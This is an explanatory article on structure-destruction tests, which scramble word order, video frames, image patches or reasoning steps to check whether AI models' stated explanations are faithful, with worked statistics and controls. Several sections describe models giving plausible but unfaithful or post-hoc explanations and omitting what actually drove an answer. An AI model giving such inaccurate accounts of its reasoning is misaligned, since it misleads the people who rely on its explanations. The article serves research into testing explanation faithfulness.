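# Testing whether AI models use the reasons their explanations give, by destroying the structure of the input

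## What structure-destruction tests are and what they are meant to show

In a structure-destruction test, researchers scramble the arrangement of an AI model's input, change the pieces themselves as little as possible, and check whether the model's answer changes. They have run such tests on the words of a sentence, the frames of a video, the patches of an image and the written steps of a model's own reasoning. The purpose is usually to check an explanation that the answer depended on the arrangement. If the model gives the same answer after the scrambling, that explanation is in doubt.

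Suppose a language model is given the sentence "The guard arrested the thief" and asked who ended up in custody. It answers "the thief" and explains that the thief is the object of the verb. That reason concerns who did what to whom, which English conveys mostly through word order. An experimenter then asks the same question about the shuffled words "guard thief the the arrested", and the model still answers "the thief". An English reader couldn't identify the object of the verb in the shuffled words. The stated reason therefore can't account for the second answer, and it may not have accounted for the first.

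This result alone can only raise doubt about whether the model used word order in the intact sentence, though. Guards arrest thieves much more often than thieves arrest guards, so a model could get the answer from the vocabulary alone when the words are shuffled, and might still use their order when they aren't.

### Structure and content

Structure is the order, position or logical sequence of an input's parts, and content is the parts themselves. "The guard arrested the thief" and "The thief arrested the guard" have the same content but different structures, so they describe different events. Researchers often call content without its order a "bag of words" or, for video, a "bag of frames".

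| Input | Content | Structure | Common ways to destroy the structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | the words | word order | shuffle, reverse, sort alphabetically |
| Video | the frames | order in time | shuffle, reverse |
| Image | the patches | position in the picture | shuffle the patches |
| Written reasoning | the steps | sequence, and the logical link from one step to the next | reorder the steps, corrupt one of them |

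The last row fits the definition loosely, because corrupting a step changes some content in order to break the logic. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) use a broader category, the "destructive transformation", which is any change that turns a valid input into one for which no label is correct. This includes sorting, reversing or shuffling the words, as well as deleting half of them, but only the first three isolate structure, because they keep all the words.

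Even pure reordering rarely removes every trace of the original arrangement. Sadhu and Cooper (2026) point out in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* that the physical state of objects can reveal the original order of shuffled frames. For example, a burning candle is longer in an earlier frame, wherever that frame ends up. A model that uses such a leftover cue still has access to the structure the experimenter meant to remove.

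### Tokens and position codes

Before a model processes an input, software splits it into tokens, small units that the model represents as lists of numbers. A text token is a word or part of one. An image token usually corresponds to a patch of the image, and a single video frame can yield many tokens. Most current models are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. For each pair of tokens, attention computes a score that controls how much information passes from one to the other.

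Attention on its own takes no account of order. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, gives the standard demonstration: if X is the list of tokens and P is any reshuffling of it, then

Attn(PX) = P · Attn(X).

Shuffling the input to this operation shuffles its output in the same way and changes nothing else. A network with only this operation would compute the same representation for "thief" whether the thief made the arrest or was arrested.

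Designers therefore add a position code, which marks each token's place in the sequence. In the simplest version, the model adds a position vector to the word vector, which Li compares to labelling the token "position 137". Relative codes adjust the attention score between two tokens according to the distance between them. Rotary codes rotate the vectors that attention compares, each by an angle proportional to its token's position, so that position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

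Position codes are one of several ways order gets into a model. Models that generate text from left to right let each token draw only on earlier ones, and this asymmetry also carries positional information. According to *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025), the asymmetry is enough to make a network with several layers fully sensitive to position without any codes. For video, Rahman's *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) distinguishes between the sequence of pictures, the timestamps that some models receive as text, and the position index on each frame's tokens.

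In an ordinary shuffle, the tokens receive new position codes for their new places, so the model gets an input whose order is complete and definite but wrong, rather than an input with no order.

### Where stated reasons come from

A stated reason is what the answer depended on, according to the explanation. Sometimes the model writes it after answering. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes this as predict-then-explain, in which the model produces an answer from the input, then an explanation from both the input and the answer. Text written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it, so it can at best be an accurate report of what the answer depended on.

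A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. The written steps can affect the answer because the model generates text in cycles, each time computing one token, adding it to the text so far, and starting again from the longer sequence. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph et al., 2025) stresses that this sequence is the only thing that carries information from one cycle to the next.

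A chain of thought that comes before an answer doesn't necessarily influence it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" only for cases in which the answer is determined before the chain begins. The chain is then a rationale, and a reader can't tell from the text whether it is that or reasoning that influenced the answer.

The remaining source is people, as when a researcher asserts that a model understands syntax or follows the motion in a video, though the model itself has offered no explanation. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, examined the claim that language models "know syntax" and argued that anyone who makes it should at minimum show that the model is sensitive to word order. *ORDO* (2026), on training video models to distinguish fine movements, claims that the trained model does use the order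 of the frames.

Most studies that shuffle words, frames or patches test claims of this kind that people make about models. Their results bear on a rationale or chain of thought written by a model only when that text mentions the structure that the experimenter destroyed. Suppose a model labels a film review negative and gives the word "tedious" as its reason. Shuffling the review leaves "tedious" in place, so we would expect the label to stay the same if the explanation is right. But if the model's reason is that "the reviewer praises the cast, then takes it back", the explanation refers to an order, and an unchanged label is a problem for it.

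### Faithful and plausible explanations

These tests concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The standard source for this distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that reads well but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. They suggest this may be the worst outcome, presumably worse than no explanation, because the judge will act on it.

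They also conclude from the distinction that a test of faithfulness should not use human opinion of an explanation's quality. Anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. The test should also ignore whether the answer is correct because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, a model can get a question wrong and still give a faithful account of why it answered as it did. Barez and colleagues include sound reasoning among their criteria for a faithful chain of thought, though they grant that a model may itself reason badly. For testing, it seems better to assess soundness separately, because otherwise a faithful record of a mistake will score as unfaithful.

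If reading an explanation isn't enough to judge it, researchers can treat it as a claim and try to disprove it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how researchers did this for heat maps, which mark the words that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. They erased those words and checked whether the decision changed. A structure-destruction test does the same with the arrangement of the input. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about erasure also applies to these tests. An explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a gap between the two, and one counterexample proves little. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

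### The inference and where it can fail

A structure-destruction test starts with an explanation that attributes a model's answer to some structure in the input. If the attribution is right, destroying that structure should change the answer, so an unchanged answer makes the attribution less credible. People also reason in the other direction and count a changed answer as evidence for the explanation.

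An unchanged answer may reflect redundancy, meaning that the structure is informative but the content alone is enough to reach the answer. The guard and the thief example is such a case. But if the sentence is "The nurse thanked the surgeon" and the question is who received the thanks, the words alone don't determine the answer, so a model that keeps answering correctly over many shuffles must be getting the order from somewhere.

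Redundancy can take several forms, and whether the explanation was accurate depends on which one occurred. The model may have ignored order in both runs, in which case the explanation was false. It may have used order in the intact sentence and fallen back on vocabulary when the order was gone. Barez and colleagues describe this possibility for arithmetic, where a model can reach √144 = 12 by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144 or by calculation, and one route can take over if the other fails. Or the model may have worked out the likely original order from the words and then applied its grammar to that order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) centers on this last idea, that order rarely adds information when the words usually determine it. If the model reconstructed the order, "the thief is the object of the verb" could be a fair description of both runs.

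Authors differ in how much they conclude when a model keeps its answer after the input's structure is destroyed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models which keep their answers on meaningless input "are not using the right kind of information". *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) goes further and treats accuracy that survives frame shuffling as "definitive evidence" of a bag-of-frames model. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026) is more cautious about the same kind of comparison and says that a near-zero gain from order does not establish that the model ignores temporal information. The cautious reading is right unless the tester has shown that the questions can't be answered without the structure.

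A changed answer or a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that lost structure was the cause. "Guard thief the the arrested" is unlike nearly anything in a model's training text, and a model may fail on it simply because the input is strange. Barez and colleagues raise this problem about edited chains of thought, where deleting or rewording a step can leave a text that the model would never have produced, and they call separating the two explanations an open challenge. Sun makes a similar point about erasing highlighted words. Researchers dispute how often unfamiliarity is the cause.

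### Sensitivity, necessity and use

Much confusion in this literature comes from failing to separate three claims. The first is that the answer is sensitive to the structure, meaning that it tends to change when the input is rearranged. This is a claim about behaviour, and a shuffle measures it fairly directly. The second is that the structure is necessary, so that the model could not have reached the answer without it. The third is that the model used the structure in the way the explanation describes, which is a claim about what happened inside the model on the original input.

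A model can use the structure of a sentence even when that structure isn't necessary for the answer. It might parse "The guard arrested the thief" and also be able to guess the answer from the vocabulary. Sensitivity and necessity together also don't establish that the model uses the structure in the way its explanation describes. Suppose a model always picks the last noun. In a random shuffle "guard" follows "thief" half the time, so the model's answer changes half the time, and it can't answer without an order. Yet "the thief is the object of the verb" is a false account of what it did. (The shuffle in the original example happens to keep "thief" last, which is a good reason not to rely on a single shuffle.) Rahman argues more generally, for video, that sensitivity to shuffling shows that some temporal signal reaches the answer but doesn't show how it gets there.

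The same gap exists for written reasoning. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes down each term and reads the list back needs the earlier terms to reach 42, and changing one would give the wrong result. But "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how the program computed 42, because the list doesn't state the rule. The program could even add 10 to every number when writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would still need the written steps, but they would not mean what they appear to mean.

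An explanation can also leave out what most influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the triangle problem, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy that total into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from. Scrambling the steps would not expose the omission, because the false total comes from the question.

To support the third claim, a tester needs an input on which the stated reason and the alternatives lead to different answers. Shuffling does little to separate the last-noun rule from the grammatical one, because both depend on word order. The sentence "The guard arrested the thief in front of the mayor" does separate them, because a model that uses the object of the verb will answer "the thief", and a model that picks the last noun will answer "the mayor".

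## Turning an explanation into a prediction that can fail

A stated reason is about an answer the model has already given. To test it, a researcher works out what it implies for a changed input and then runs the model on that input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses this idea in a measure of explanations called counterfactual simulatability. Someone who has read the input, the answer and the explanation should be able to infer how the model will answer an altered input. If the reader can't infer anything about that answer, the altered input is "unsimulatable" and can't be used to test the explanation.

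*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, made about a function called randomNum(max, min). The model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. One explanation is that the parameter names "max" and "min" misled the model by suggesting a range. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". If it had still made the mistake in 26 responses after the renaming, that would have counted against the explanation.

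Unlike that edit, which changed names, a structure-destruction test changes an arrangement. The tester still has to make the same decisions, and it helps to make them in the order below.

### Naming the structure and finding items that need it

The tester first writes down which arrangement of the input the explanation refers to, precisely enough that someone else could destroy it. "The model understood the sentence" doesn't refer to any particular arrangement. "The thief is the object of the verb" refers to the positions of two nouns relative to a verb. "The reviewer praises the cast, then takes it back" refers to the order of two passages, but not to the order of the words inside them.

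The next step is to find items whose answer depends on that arrangement. Such items are rare in ordinary text. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained a small classifier to tell subjects from objects using the internal representations of each noun in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. The words alone are enough to identify the roles in "The chef chopped the onion", and the classifier did well on nouns like these at every layer. For nouns in unexpected roles, as in "The onion chopped the chef", it did well only at the later layers, where the representations included information from word order. Because expected roles are much more common, the average over all nouns was high at every layer and hid this difference.

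A baseline classifier with no access to word order was used to identify the unexpected cases. It received each noun's context-free representation, and if it predicted the wrong role, the noun went into the group where order was needed. Testers can do the same with other material by running a content-only model and keeping the items it gets wrong.

A stricter method uses pairs of inputs with the same words but different correct answers, such as "The guard arrested the thief" and "The thief arrested the guard". A model that doesn't use word order has no basis for answering the two differently, so it can't average more than 50% on such pairs, whatever it has learned about guards and thieves.

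A third method is to sort the items by how models answer them, as Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) did with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*. They first set aside the questions that both models answered without the video. They called a remaining question "semantic" if both models answered it correctly before and after two shuffles of the frames, and "temporal" if either model got it right in the original order but wrong after shuffling.

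The rule for temporal questions is risky because models also change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, then gave them the same questions with the answer options in a different order, which shouldn't matter. One small model scored 63.2% and then 63.1%, but 130 of its right answers became wrong and 129 of its wrong answers became right. A rule that selects the questions a model got right before and wrong after would classify those 130 as dependent on the order of the options. If the tester then used the same answers to measure the effect of shuffling on those questions, accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%. Rahman guards against this by selecting items with one family of models and testing a different family on them. Somebody should still read the selected items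 because, as Sadhu and Cooper note, a model's failure on shuffled frames doesn't prove that the answer can't be recovered from them.

### Choosing the operation and its grain

Different operations preserve different features of the input, and only some operations imply a particular new answer. The examples below all start from the sentence "The guard arrested the thief" and the question of who ended up in custody.

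| Operation | Result | What the tester can predict if the model uses grammar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle | "thief the guard the arrested" | fewer correct answers |
| Sort alphabetically | "arrested guard the the thief" | fewer correct answers |
| Reverse | "thief the arrested guard the" | fewer correct answers |
| Swap two parts | "The thief arrested the guard" | "the guard" |
| Delete a part | "The guard arrested" | no answer is available from the text |
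| Replace a part | "The guard arrested the smuggler" | "the smuggler" |

Deleting and replacing also change the content, so they are better suited to written reasoning, where a tester may want to change one intermediate result and see whether the final answer changes to match. Anyone can reproduce a sort exactly. Reversal keeps every word next to its original neighbours, so a model could in principle read the sentence backwards. A random shuffle can leave phrases intact by chance, especially in short inputs, so Gupta and colleagues reshuffled each text until no original pair of adjacent words remained.

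The grain, or the size of the pieces the tester moves, should match the explanation. For the film review, the tester should swap the passage of praise with the passage that withdraws it, leaving both readable. Shuffling all the words would also destroy the grammar of every sentence, so a changed answer could come from damage to something that isn't part of the explanation.

A fine-grained change can still be severe. Papadimitriou and colleagues also scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. This roughly preserved whether a noun came early or late, but it brought their classifier close to chance on nouns in unexpected roles. The classifier still did well on nouns in expected roles. The light scramble therefore showed that a noun's approximate position was not sufficient to classify the nouns in unexpected roles, which a full shuffle couldn't have shown.

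### Predicting a drop and predicting an answer

Before running the test, the tester should write down what result the explanation implies, what result rival explanations imply, and how large a change will count. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having changed a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not having changed it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. Results between these thresholds don't count for either side.

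"Accuracy will fall" is a weak prediction, since accuracy can also fall because the input looks strange, the model replies in an unexpected format, or by chance. These causes rarely push a model towards one particular wrong answer, so a prediction of the specific new answer is less likely to come true by accident. Swapping the guard and the thief in the earlier sentence about the mayor gives "The thief arrested the guard in front of the mayor". The answer should now be "the guard" if the model uses the object of the verb, "the mayor" if it picks the last noun, and probably "the thief" if it relies on vocabulary. The new sentence is also grammatical, so it is less likely than a shuffled one to affect the answer just by looking strange.

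Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, call this criterion "flip to target". They gave models chains of invented facts to follow, and for each step they prepared an alternative that led to a different final answer, the target, which they knew in advance. The model's answer could then match the target, change to something else, or stay the same. Only a match indicates that the content of the step influenced the answer, since a change to something else may show only that the intervention disrupted the model. Rahman uses the same logic when scoring reversed videos against reversed labels.

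The rate at which answers flip to the target should also be compared with a baseline. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane copied a model's internal values for the altered step into the matching place in the original run, the answer flipped to the target in 77% of cases. When they copied the values to a random place instead, the answer still flipped to the target in 11% of cases. Blind guessing among five options would hit the target 20% of the time. If there are only two options, every changed answer is the target, so counting flips to the target is no stricter than counting changed answers.

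### The read-out and the baselines

The read-out is how the tester collects the answer, either immediately or after letting the model reason. It can change the result a good deal when the tester intervenes on written reasoning, and it has to be the same for intact and altered inputs.

The read-out includes the rule that extracts an answer from the model's text. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied a different rule to the same text from one model, and its reported accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Sadhu and Cooper found something similar when they compared two ways of training a video model. One version scored 7.9 points lower on a set of real videos, but the scoring program couldn't read about a tenth of its responses. On the questions where both versions gave readable answers, that version scored 0.8 points higher. In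 a shuffling test, a model that responds to a scrambled input by remarking on the scrambling may also be marked wrong, so the tester should report unreadable answers separately.

Models that reason before answering often give different answers when asked the same question again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores. He advises against reducing this noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, because a lower temperature changes the behaviour under study.

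Two baselines show how much of the score could depend on order. In the first, the model gets the question and answer options without the sentence or video. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o could answer up to half the questions in two well-known video benchmarks this way. If a model scores 75% with intact inputs and 70% without any, the input adds only 5 points, and shuffling it can't lower the score by much more than that unless the shuffled input misleads the model.

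In the second baseline, the model gets a single unit of the input, such as one frame or one sentence. This separates the need for several units from the need to have them in order. In Rahman's results for questions about speed, two families of video models each gained 11 points from seeing the full video instead of one frame, but putting the frames in the right order accounted for only 5 points in one family and 1 in the other. The first frame of a video can reveal which event came first, so Rahman repeated the check with a frame from the middle.

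### Three measures

Suppose there are n items. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model is right on item i when it is intact and 0 if it is wrong, and let c′ᵢ be the same for the shuffled version. Order sensitivity, in the form that Sadhu and Cooper use for video, is

order sensitivity = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − c′ᵢ).

This equals intact accuracy minus shuffled accuracy. Computing it item by item gives the same average but also records which items changed, which the error estimate below requires. With several shuffles per item, c′ᵢ is the share of shuffled versions the model got right.

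The second measure ignores correctness. If aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the model's answers to the intact and shuffled versions, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, then

answer change = (1/n) Σ 1(aᵢ ≠ a′ᵢ).

When a model switches from one wrong answer to another, answer change increases but order sensitivity stays the same. Answer change is usually the better measure for testing a stated reason, because a model can have a reason for a wrong answer too.

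The third measure requires a target tᵢ, the new answer that the explanation implies for item i. Over the m items that have one,

flip to target = (1/m) Σ 1(a′ᵢ = tᵢ).

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane include only items that the model answered correctly, and in the required format, before the intervention. This makes a flip easy to interpret, but the result applies only to items the model can already answer.

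### A small drop that settles little

Suppose a tester runs 200 items and gets these results:

| | Right when shuffled | Wrong when shuffled | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right when intact | 136 | 14 | 150 |
| Wrong when intact | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 73%. Order sensitivity is (14 − 10)/200, or 2 points. The model may still use order despite this small difference.

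The uncertainty comes from the 24 items, 12% of the total, on which correctness changed. For paired results like these the standard error is

√((0.12 − 0.02²)/200) ≈ 0.0245,

or 2.45 points, and the 95% interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 2.45, which runs from about −2.8 to 6.8. Miller recommends this paired calculation whenever both conditions use the same questions. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a much wider interval, from about −6.6 to 10.6. He also warns that questions about the same passage aren't independent, and that allowing for this made the standard error three times larger on one reading test. The same caution applies to several shuffles of one item.

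The interval includes both zero and a loss of 6 points. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the common mistake of reporting a non-significant result as "no effect" when it shows only an absence of evidence for one. With 200 items and changes on 12% of them, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the true drop is about 7 points or more.

The small net figure also combines larger gains and losses. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals and found identical accuracy in 145 of 1,707 cases. In 128 of those 145, the two models got different questions right. In the shuffling example, some of the 10 gains could be lucky guesses. If shuffling made the model guess at random on the 50 four-option items it had got wrong, it would get about 12 right by chance, which would offset real losses on other items.

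The 24 changes don't show that the model uses order, either. Ku's small model changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 25% of questions, and when Ku asked it the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 45% of questions. Ku attributes the changes to randomness, which is plausible since gains and losses were almost equal. A tester can check this by running the intact items twice and counting how many answers change.

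### Setting an equivalence margin in advance

To support the claim that shuffling makes no important difference, the tester needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method. The tester decides beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true effect is above the margin and one against the possibility that it is below minus the margin. If both tests reject, the tester can conclude that the effect is too small to matter. With each test at the 5% level, both reject when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

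In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −2.0 to 6.0 points. If the tester had set a margin of ±5 points, the result would fail to show equivalence, and the tester should report the test as inconclusive. Without a margin set in advance, the tester could look at the interval and then decide that 6 points was negligible.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) fixes a margin of 2 points before any paired test. It also reports the smallest margin at which each comparison would have passed, so that readers with other standards can judge for themselves. For the 200 items, that smallest margin is about 6 points. The paper also compares its chosen margin with the differences between training runs of the same model, which were about 2 points. A margin much smaller than those differences would be hard to meet and not very meaningful.

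The required number of items can be worked out beforehand. Singh gives the formula

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / margin)²,

where d is the share of items whose correctness differs between the two conditions. It gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. At d = 0.12 and a margin of ±2 points, n is 1,855. For ±5 points it is 297, so 200 items would be too few even for the looser margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items, and any true difference, however small, raises it further. Ku's small model illustrates the cost of a noisy model: with 25% of items changing, 1,037 questions were too few to show equivalence within ±2 points, and the formula asks for nearly 3,900. GPT-5 changed on only 5 of the same questions and passed easily.

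### Dilution

A precise estimate can still mislead if most of the items don't need order. Suppose only 30 of the 200 items need it, each of these has two options, and the model gets all 30 right when they are intact. After shuffling, it gets 15 of them right, as expected from guessing, and its results on the other 170 don't change. Accuracy on the items that need order has fallen to chance, but overall accuracy has fallen by only 15/200, or 7.5 percentage points.

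The overall drop is the share of items that need order multiplied by the drop on those items, here 15% × 50 points. A tester who selected the 30 items beforehand would see the full 50-point drop, with a 95% interval from about 32 to 68, a clear result despite the small sample. Dilution could also explain the earlier example. If 8 of those 200 items had needed order and the model had gone from getting all 8 right to getting 4 right, that alone would have produced the 2-point drop.

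With a larger test set in the same proportions, the shuffled and intact results would count as equivalent under a margin of ±10 points, even if the model depended completely on order wherever order mattered. Before choosing a margin, the tester should therefore estimate how large the drop would be if the explanation were true, and set the margin well below that.

Dilution is common. In the seven video benchmarks that Feng and colleagues sorted, between 9% and 23% of questions were temporal. These shares are rough because they depend on two models from 2024 and many questions fitted none of the categories. But in the benchmark with the lowest share, a model that got every temporal question wrong after shuffling would drop by less than 9 points. Rahman's results by question type show the same pattern within one benchmark. The two families of models lost 17 and 15 points overall when the frames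 were out of order, but each lost 37 points on questions about how an object's attributes changed and 1 point on questions about which action took place.

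## Telling lost structure from unfamiliar input

Even on well-chosen items, a model's performance may drop sharply because the altered input is unfamiliar rather than because its structure is lost. This is the main objection to structure-destruction tests, and it applies equally to deleted words, blanked-out pixels and rewritten reasoning steps. Machine learning usually assumes that a model's inputs will resemble its training data, and researchers call inputs that don't "out-of-distribution".

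The objection comes from work on heat maps for images, which researchers tested by blanking out the pixels marked as important. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, trace it to two 2017 papers, which pointed out that a blanked-out image might confuse a classifier no matter which pixels were missing.

### Removing and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect could be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with an average colour, a standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on photographs damaged in this way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information to label most of the photographs, so most of the original network's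 drop in accuracy can't have come from missing information.

Their benchmark, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), builds on this result. The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their supposed importance, blanks out the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains five new networks at each level. If a heat map is good, blanking out its top-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more than blanking out random ones, but for several popular methods it did not.

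O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied retraining to word order. They trained small language models on Wikipedia to predict the next word, and gave each model 512 tokens of earlier text as well as the text just before the prediction. They changed only the earlier text, and did so in training as well as in testing. Their measure compares three separately trained models:

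information removed = (L_shuffled − L_intact) / (L_none − L_intact),

where L is the average prediction error with the earlier text shuffled, intact or absent. A value of 0 means that the shuffle cost nothing, and 1 means that the shuffled text was no more useful than none.

| Change to the earlier text | Information removed, next 256 tokens | Information removed, 256 tokens after that |
| --- | --- | --- |
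| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the preceding passage of the same article | 55% | 69% |

These models were trained on altered text, so unfamiliarity can't explain the losses. O'Connor and Andreas then gave text with the same changes to a model trained on ordinary text. Deleting words harmed that model considerably, although a retrained model given only the nouns had lost just 20% of the information over the first 256 tokens. Shuffling words within groups of three was among the mildest changes under both methods. For these models, unfamiliarity seems to have distorted the results of deletion much more than those of light shuffling.

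### What retraining changes

A retrained network is a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on another way of explaining image classifiers, describes ROAR as indicating the key features in the dataset more than measuring a particular model. But a stated reason concerns a particular model. If a model answers questions about guards and thieves by parsing the sentence, a new model trained on shuffled sentences would learn that guards usually arrest thieves, and its accuracy would recover. Shuffling would still have removed the word order that the original model used.

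To argue for retraining, Hooker and colleagues simulated data with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal, and removed the other 12 first. A linear model that they didn't retrain lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues count the first result as an error because the 12 features were uninformative, but the original model did use them. All 16 features shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model gives weight to the 12 so that it can estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Retraining correctly shows that the task doesn't require the 12 features, but it wrongly suggests that the original model didn't use them.

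If accuracy recovers after retraining, the original drop may have come from unfamiliarity, or the retrained model may have learned another way to do the task. If accuracy stays low, the content alone probably isn't enough for a model of this kind. That helps rule out the possibility that the structure was redundant, but it doesn't show that the original model used it.

Retraining can also teach a model to exploit traces of the damage. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier only on the outlines of the removed areas. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one given the full images. A model trained on shuffled video could likewise learn to recover the order of the frames, for example from the length of a burning candle.

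Rong and colleagues responded by making the damage harder to detect. They filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. When they ranked eight heat-map methods by removing the most important pixels first, the rankings with and without retraining now largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.15. This suggests that a more natural-looking change makes retraining less necessary, which helps testers who can't retrain a large commercial model.

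### Arbitrary responses

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the objection needs a better argument. They say the cause of a drop is clear for any one trained model, because the tester replaced some words and this changed the prediction. The problem is that the new prediction may not reflect what the model learned. Suppose a model has learned to label single words as positive or negative, and a tester replaces a word with a blank marker that never occurred in that training. The model's response to the marker can't come from the training data, so it depends largely on the network's random starting values and on design choices. People expect an explanation to describe what the model learned, but here it partly describes the effects of those starting values and choices.

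To measure the effect, Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways, including deleting them, replacing them with a blank marker and hiding them from attention. On one sentiment task, setting the words' internal vectors to zero left accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the marker did. The same words were missing in both cases, so the difference must come from how they were removed.

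Their remedy is to add a damaged copy of each example, with the original label, during training. Accuracy on damaged inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, accuracy on intact inputs fell by 0.7 points on average, and the methods of removal then gave almost the same results. Unlike ROAR, this procedure lets the tester evaluate explanations of the same model that was trained this way. However, it suits deletion better than shuffling, because training a model on shuffled sentences with their original labels would encourage it to ignore word order, which is the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

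### What shuffling adds

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside models when their input loses its structure, in *From Noise to Narrative*. They used sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal values into a limited number of active "concepts" from a large set. They shuffled text in pieces of different sizes, gave it to a language model with 160 million parameters, and counted the active concepts. The counts below are for the ninth of the model's 12 layers, where the effect was greatest.

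| Size of the shuffled pieces | Average number of active concepts |
| --- | --- |
| Intact text | 67.6 |
| 30 words | 71.4 |
| 10 words | 80.2 |
| 6 words | 91.5 |
| 2 words | 130.4 |
| 1 word | 149.0 |

Shuffling more than doubled the number of active concepts, though one might expect fewer if it only removed information. The number hardly changed in the first three layers, so the increase arises as the model processes the text. The effect was much weaker in an image model, where shuffling the smallest patches raised the count from 966 to 1,004 in the sixth layer and by fewer than eight in every other layer.

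Shuffling a text can create phrases that the original didn't contain. "The cast is good, not the script" has the same words as "The cast is not good, the script", but only the second contains the phrase "not good". If a model's rating of the film changes, the cause could be the new phrase rather than the loss of the original order. Results from Suresh and colleagues suggest that something similar happens inside the model, where concepts that the original text didn't activate can influence the answer.

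The evidence that they influence it is weak. The number of active concepts predicted which shuffled images the model would mislabel only slightly better than chance (a score of 61, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect). The sparse autoencoders were trained on ordinary text and images, so part of the increase in active concepts may come from the autoencoders handling unfamiliar internal values poorly. Both models in the shuffling experiments were also small.

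### Controls for a drop

One test swaps the film review's praise for the cast with the passage that withdraws it. If the model's label changes, several controls can help show why.

| Control | Example | What it helps to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched damage that spares the structure | Swap two passages of similar length whose order doesn't matter | Any disruption of this size changes the answer |
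| Paraphrase | Reword both passages and keep their order | The answer depends on the exact wording |
| Fluency filter | Discard altered reviews that a language model finds very improbable | A few garbled texts cause the drop |
| Graded doses | Shuffle in pieces of 30, 10, 2 and 1 words | The result is peculiar to one severe level of damage |
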